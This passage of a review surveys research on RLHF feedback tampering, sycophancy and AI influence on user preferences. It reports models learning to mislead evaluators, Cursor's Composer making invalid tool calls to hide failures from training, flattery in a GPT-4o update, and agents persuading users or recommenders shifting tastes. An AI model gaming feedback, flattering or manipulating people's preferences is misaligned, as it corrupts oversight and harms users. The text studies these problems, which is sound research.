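Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast doubt on the results for story questions. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they reran the version with general chat preferences, using the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

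When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the truncation but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Truncation therefore can't fully explain the original pattern, which also depended on the older model or the way it answered. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retest the other two versions. Wen and colleagues defended the setup in a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They said that truncation is common in popular training software and that real raters also lack time to check long documents.

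The programming result looks more reliable. The code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result. However, the evaluators judged finished models, and their verdicts were not used in training. Wen and colleagues therefore measured how well a model could mislead evaluators. Misleading them would become feedback tampering if developers trained the next reward model on their verdicts.

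OpenAI trained on ratings from real users before releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed.

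OpenAI's checks relied partly on the same kind of approval, and a model that pleases its raters can also pass a trial that asks users whether they like it. A small group of users tried the update before launch and seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users.

The coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to avoid bad scores. Their system originally discarded examples containing an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. The developers then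 counted invalid calls as bad examples, which fixed the problem. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

The broken calls come close to feedback tampering as Everitt and colleagues defined it in 2021. The developers were counting on failed work to show up in the data, and the model's behaviour kept it out. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but training could have strengthened the behaviour without the model understanding its effect. They also argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. That is only true of hacks that somebody notices, and a user who never learns that the assistant steered them away from a booking can't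 report it.

### Sycophancy

Many researchers blame RLHF for sycophancy, on the theory that people like answers that agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward increases it. In their idealised version of RLHF, training maximises reward while penalising distance from the base model, which here means the model as it was before this stage. The trained model then gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability

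π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when, among the base model's answers, agreeing goes together with a high value of exp(βr).

Suppose the base model agrees with the user 40% of the time and the strength is 1. Agreeing earns a reward of 1, and correcting the user earns 0. Agreement then gets a weight of 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09, and correction gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the trained model agrees about 1.09/(1.09 + 0.6) ≈ 64% of the time. Doubling the strength raises this to 83%. A base model that agreed only 1% of the time would agree less than 3% of the time after training at strength 1, because there is little agreement to amplify.

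The reward comes from comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers. Under weak optimisation, the change in agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, so agreement can fall even when a majority prefers it. Suppose raters prefer 90% of the agreeing answers to a correction by 60 to 40, but reject the other 10% by 99 to 1. The average log-odds is about −0.09, so very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement. At strength 1, the mildly popular answers outweigh the strongly rejected ones, and agreement rises from 40% to 47%. A developer who checked only a lightly trained model could wrongly conclude that heavier training would also reduce agreement.

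To see how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing such mistakes. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the rest.

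They also derived the smallest correction that prevents training from increasing agreement, measured by how little it changes the trained model. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief:

λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over the base model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with 40% agreement, the penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 40%. The correction doesn't reduce sycophancy that was there before. It also requires developers to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, even while training pushes the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in a full training run.

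Reward optimisation only partly explains sycophancy in language models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from those trained only to predict text to the released assistants. In one test, they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards the claimed answer, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, the earliest and released versions gave more weight to the same source.

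In another test, the user objected to the model's correct answer without giving a reason or an alternative. The earliest models mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Models already did this after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced the behaviour in the Tülu-3 family, but in the OLMo-2 family it grew at each stage.

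These findings are compatible with the formula, which starts from whatever model the earlier stages produced. But they mean developers can't assume that a sycophantic assistant became so by pursuing approval. Yao and colleagues ran their main tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured only which letter the model chose, so the results may differ for longer answers and for models that reason before answering.

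Sycophancy is not always tampering. If raters already prefer answers that agree with them, their feedback accurately records that preference, and a model that agrees is following a flawed reward. Sycophancy becomes tampering when the model's answers make the feedback less reliable in a way the developers assumed would not happen, and that feedback then trains the reward. A false report of a successful booking does this by misleading the user about what they are rating. Praise that makes a user check the answer less carefully could do it too, but it is much harder to distinguish from praise that the user simply likes.

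### Skewed comparison data

A model can also skew the feedback even when every rater judges well. *Alignment Tampering* used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained to link the quality of its answers with an irrelevant habit. When a prompt contained "can you", about half of the model's answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the best and worst as a comparison for training.

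In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. A survey of human raters gave a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. The raters were choosing the better answers, but a comparison records only which answer won, not why. When two answers were otherwise similar, a reward model trained on these pairs favoured the one that mentioned "AI" in 77% of cases. GPT-4.1 itself had preferred the version without "AI" in 79% of such cases.

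The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100% under reinforcement learning, and also under direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. When the researchers used the skewed comparisons to train two other models without the built-in link, the share rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. They also mixed skewed pairs into an ordinary dataset, trained a reward model on the mixture and used it to pick the best of several answers. When 5% of the pairs were skewed, the share rose about as much as with the original skewed dataset.

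Unbiased reward models did not prevent the habit from growing. Four independent reward models all preferred answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. They still increased the habit when researchers used them to select the best of several answers from the specially trained model, because the answers with "AI" were better. Neither the feedback nor the reward was corrupted in this case. When the researchers removed the link between the habit and quality, the habit no longer grew. This suggests having raters compare answers that differ only in the habit, although developers would first have to know which habit to look for.

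Existing remedies for reward hacking made the model mention "AI" less often, but mainly by limiting how much its answers improved. With two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, the trained models mentioned "AI" in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but beat the original model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third design, the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons but mentioned "AI" in every answer. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons suppressed the habit by the fifth round, but quality improved more slowly. A detector that looked for two separate clusters of answers had a false positive rate of 56%.

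The researchers built the link between habit and quality themselves, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. A case at OpenAI shows that a model's outputs can carry a habit into later training without anyone intending it, though the mechanism was somewhat different because the reward directly encouraged the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing tendency to mention goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the responses' mentions of goblins. The reward meant to encourage the personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Mentions also rose in answers without the personality, and many answers containing them ended up in the data for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the personality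 in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its coding assistant needed an explicit instruction not to mention goblins.

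## When the agent changes what people want

Everitt and colleagues assume that the user's true preferences are fixed, so an agent in their model can mislead or replace the people who give feedback, but it can't change what the user wants. Real preferences do change, and an agent that talks to people can help change them. Preference influence is a change, caused by an agent's actions, in what a person wants, as opposed to what they report.

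### Persuading the user to want rocks

The worked example can be changed so that the agent talks to the user instead of asking the fool. The user wants diamonds and says so. The agent spends step 2 persuading the user that rocks are better, then gathers a rock at step 3. If asked now, the user would sincerely answer "rock". The plan earns 0 by the user's original preferences but 1 by the new ones, which is twice the expected value of searching for diamonds. If persuasion takes one action and lasts, it is worthwhile for the agent under the same condition as asking the fool, however long the episode is.

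Direct learning could withstand the fool because a misleading answer doesn't alter what the user wants. It gives no protection against persuasion. Write θ₂ for the user's preference after the agent's first action. The identity that stopped the agent from steering its own beliefs becomes

E[P(θ₂ | D) | π] = P(θ₂ | π).

The right side now depends on the plan π. If persuasion always works, the probability that the user will want rocks is 1 under the persuading plan and 0 under the other plan. The causal influence diagram again has a path from action to reward, this time through the user's preference. A perfect likelihood doesn't help, because the persuaded user really does want rocks and the agent is not mistaken about anything.

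The designers could tell the agent to always serve the user's first preference. Persuading the user would then earn the agent no extra reward, but it would also keep delivering diamonds to a user who had changed their mind without the agent's influence.

### Whose preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover agents that can change what people want. The model adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the agent's behaviour. A transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a takes the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times.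 If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and the designers have to choose which reward functions count.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out hating them and scores each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original preferences. Assuming the original Bob scores doing nothing at 0, a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, because three showings, each scored by Bob as he is at the time, earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Under his initial preferences, the same three showings earn −300, so the system leaves him alone. Under his final preferences, even a single showing earns +100.

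Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Influence pays if later gains outweigh its cost |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the agent | No credit for helping the person improve on that course |
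| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the agent must leave their development unchanged | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks still pay, and the agent is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have; none may rate the policy worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

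Several of these objectives roughly resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. RLHF is similar to optimising final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, so their ratings reflect any influence it had on them. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it over a long interaction is closer to optimising initial reward.

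An agent trained on initial reward, which scores outcomes by the preferences a person starts with, can still learn to influence that person, even though later changes of mind can't raise its score. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. The agent may also push a person away from the preferences it is serving. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent serving his initial ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him one, though by his new preferences he loses 10 in reward at each step.

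ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal. A policy qualifies only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and no other policy that meets this condition is better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. In the worked example, the rule excludes persuading the user first, because gathering rocks twice is better, with a value of 2 to a user who wants rocks and 0 to one who wants diamonds. But gathering rocks twice qualifies even though the user wants diamonds. The rule prevents harm relative to inaction, but it doesn't ensure that the agent helps the person it is serving.

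Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical, though they don't prove that every possible objective must fail. More importantly, they argue that the mathematics alone may not determine whether influence is acceptable. Suppose the example involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. A child hates the lessons at first, comes to love them, and would lose interest if they stopped. The numbers could be identical, yet many parents would want the system to go ahead.

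Both long and short planning horizons can cause problems. For a simple class of deterministic problems with one irreversible change of preferences, Carroll and colleagues prove that, with a long enough horizon, real-time reward favours influencing the person whenever the average reward is higher after the change. A shorter horizon weakens that incentive, but it can also leave out the later harm done by strategies that work quickly. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks at first but eventually loses users' trust, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

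### Cutting the path through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid having to say which preferences are good. They split the environment into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A user's political views might be delicate. The agent then earns reward only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. Formally, it scores an action a by

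U(a, Z(ā)),

where U is the total reward and Z(ā) is the course the delicate part would have taken under a default action ā. Persuading the user in the worked example earns nothing under this rule, because the score for the rock uses the preference the user would have had without the persuasion.

In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person were still standing there. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way. It adapts to changes in the delicate part of the environment but gains nothing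 by causing them.

Several of the designs for fixed preferences are special cases. Planning with the current reward function holds the delicate part at its present value, while counterfactual reward lets it develop as it would under a safe policy. They therefore assume what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that the delicate part comes to no harm when nobody is trying to influence it.

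They tested this on a simulated recommender system that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had published in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click return more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Periodically, copies of the best-performing recommenders replace the worst. Under ordinary training, the system gradually encouraged predictable users to use the platform and to develop still more predictable tastes. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in tastes but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones cause more because they repeatedly show a user the same topic. The programmers built the effect of exposure on taste into the simulation, so the result shows what training does with such an effect but isn't evidence of how large the effect is in real people.

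The method also needs a value for Z(ā), which nobody can observe. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify it, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect. Choosing the default is even harder. If a friend would have talked the user into wanting rocks anyway, a baseline fixed at the start scores the rock at 0, while a baseline that follows the user's natural development scores it at 1. The second baseline also gives 1 if a rival company's agent would have done the persuading, though few people would call that development natural.

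For a real recommender, "without the system" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no platform. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a person's views might drift left or right, or become more polarised, under any of these. Choosing one as the standard means judging which changes are acceptable.

### What makes influence illegitimate

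Teachers, doctors and honest friends change what people want, and people often seek them out for that purpose. Some researchers classify all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, which would include a tutoring program that chooses the order of exercises to help students learn faster. Carroll, Chan and their co-authors look for a narrower definition by examining incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They also consider asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change.

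An intent test would separate planned influence from accidents. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intent so that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it obtain utility. The tutoring program meets this condition and seems harmless, so intent alone doesn't make influence wrong. Influence can also matter without intent. The recommender with a path-specific objective gains nothing by changing its users' tastes, yet those tastes still drift. Intent is also hard to establish in a language model, which has no explicit world model or utility function to inspect.

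Covertness comes closer to the everyday difference between manipulation and persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that hides its purpose or exploits weaknesses in judgment. Someone who doesn't notice the influence can't consent to it or resist it. But hardly anybody understands how a recommender or a chatbot chooses its output, so a strict standard would count almost all AI influence as covert, including the tutoring program's. Disclosure may not help much either. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) told some participants that a flattering reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The reply affected both groups' judgment about equally.

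One could instead ask whether the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been. This again raises the problem of choosing a baseline, and it misses influence that bypasses a person's reasoning for a good purpose. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because changing a default takes effort. Many people approve of the result, but Carroll and colleagues note that one could still object to the method for overriding people's own deliberation.

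Judging influence by whether the person later endorses it leaves the verdict to that person. By this test, the influence that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist is acceptable, because he is now glad of the change. The test can also rule out influence that a person wanted, as with Derek, who longed for encouragement to write and then hated being a poet. Also asking people in advance would help in Bob's case. For example, a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and hold its recommender to the answer. But the platform would have to give up revenue whenever the answer was "less", and people can't always say in advance which changes they would welcome.

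In the rocks example, these tests depend on facts that aren't in the reward table. The agent might have truthfully told the user that diamonds are a poor investment, or it might have exploited the user's fear of being robbed. In both cases, the user sincerely asks for rocks and the agent gets a reward of 1.

### Evidence from real people

Experiments on sycophancy show that a chatbot can change people's judgments, at least briefly. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were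 about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the situation.

The participants answered right after the conversation, so the experiment measured their immediate opinion about one dispute and what they said they intended to do, not a lasting change in how much they value their relationships. The comparison chatbot withheld such approval, which may have made people doubt themselves and caused some of the gap.

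Participants also preferred the version that affirmed them. In a preprint of the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers warn that training on such ratings could amplify sycophancy, but they didn't train a model on them.

Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found instead that AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, in a study of 1,500 participants across 30 decision settings. Most of the experts surveyed had not predicted this. The model was sycophantic, offering more considerations on the user's side, but its advice was informative enough to outweigh that bias. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the shift away from initial leanings.

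The two sets of findings on judgment are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of advice, while Schwardmann compared people's positions before and after advice. In both cases, flattery can move people towards their own side even if advice as a whole moves them the other way. The findings on demand do conflict, because Schwardmann's participants did not prefer greater sycophancy. This may be because people especially want support in a personal quarrel. Schwardmann measured decisions within an experiment, which again provides little evidence about lasting preferences.

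The largest study of behaviour outside the laboratory is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. An automated classifier found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages drafted by the assistant and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result.

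These are mostly findings about beliefs and actions. In that week's sample, the researchers detected no user who had adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own, but they could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation. They couldn't follow users across conversations, so they would have missed a slow change in what someone cares about. They also had no comparison group, so they can't say how many of these users would have reached the same beliefs without the assistant.

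User approval can fail as a check on influence. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief received a thumbs up more often than the baseline. When users had acted against their values, the thumbs-up rate was well below the baseline, often because they had noticed and regretted what they did. Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

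Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings either, but they used a standard preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts written to invite this kind of influence. The share of chosen answers that were risky changed little as the number of answers to choose from increased. Training against that preference model would probably not change the behaviour much, whereas training on users' thumbs-up ratings could reward it.
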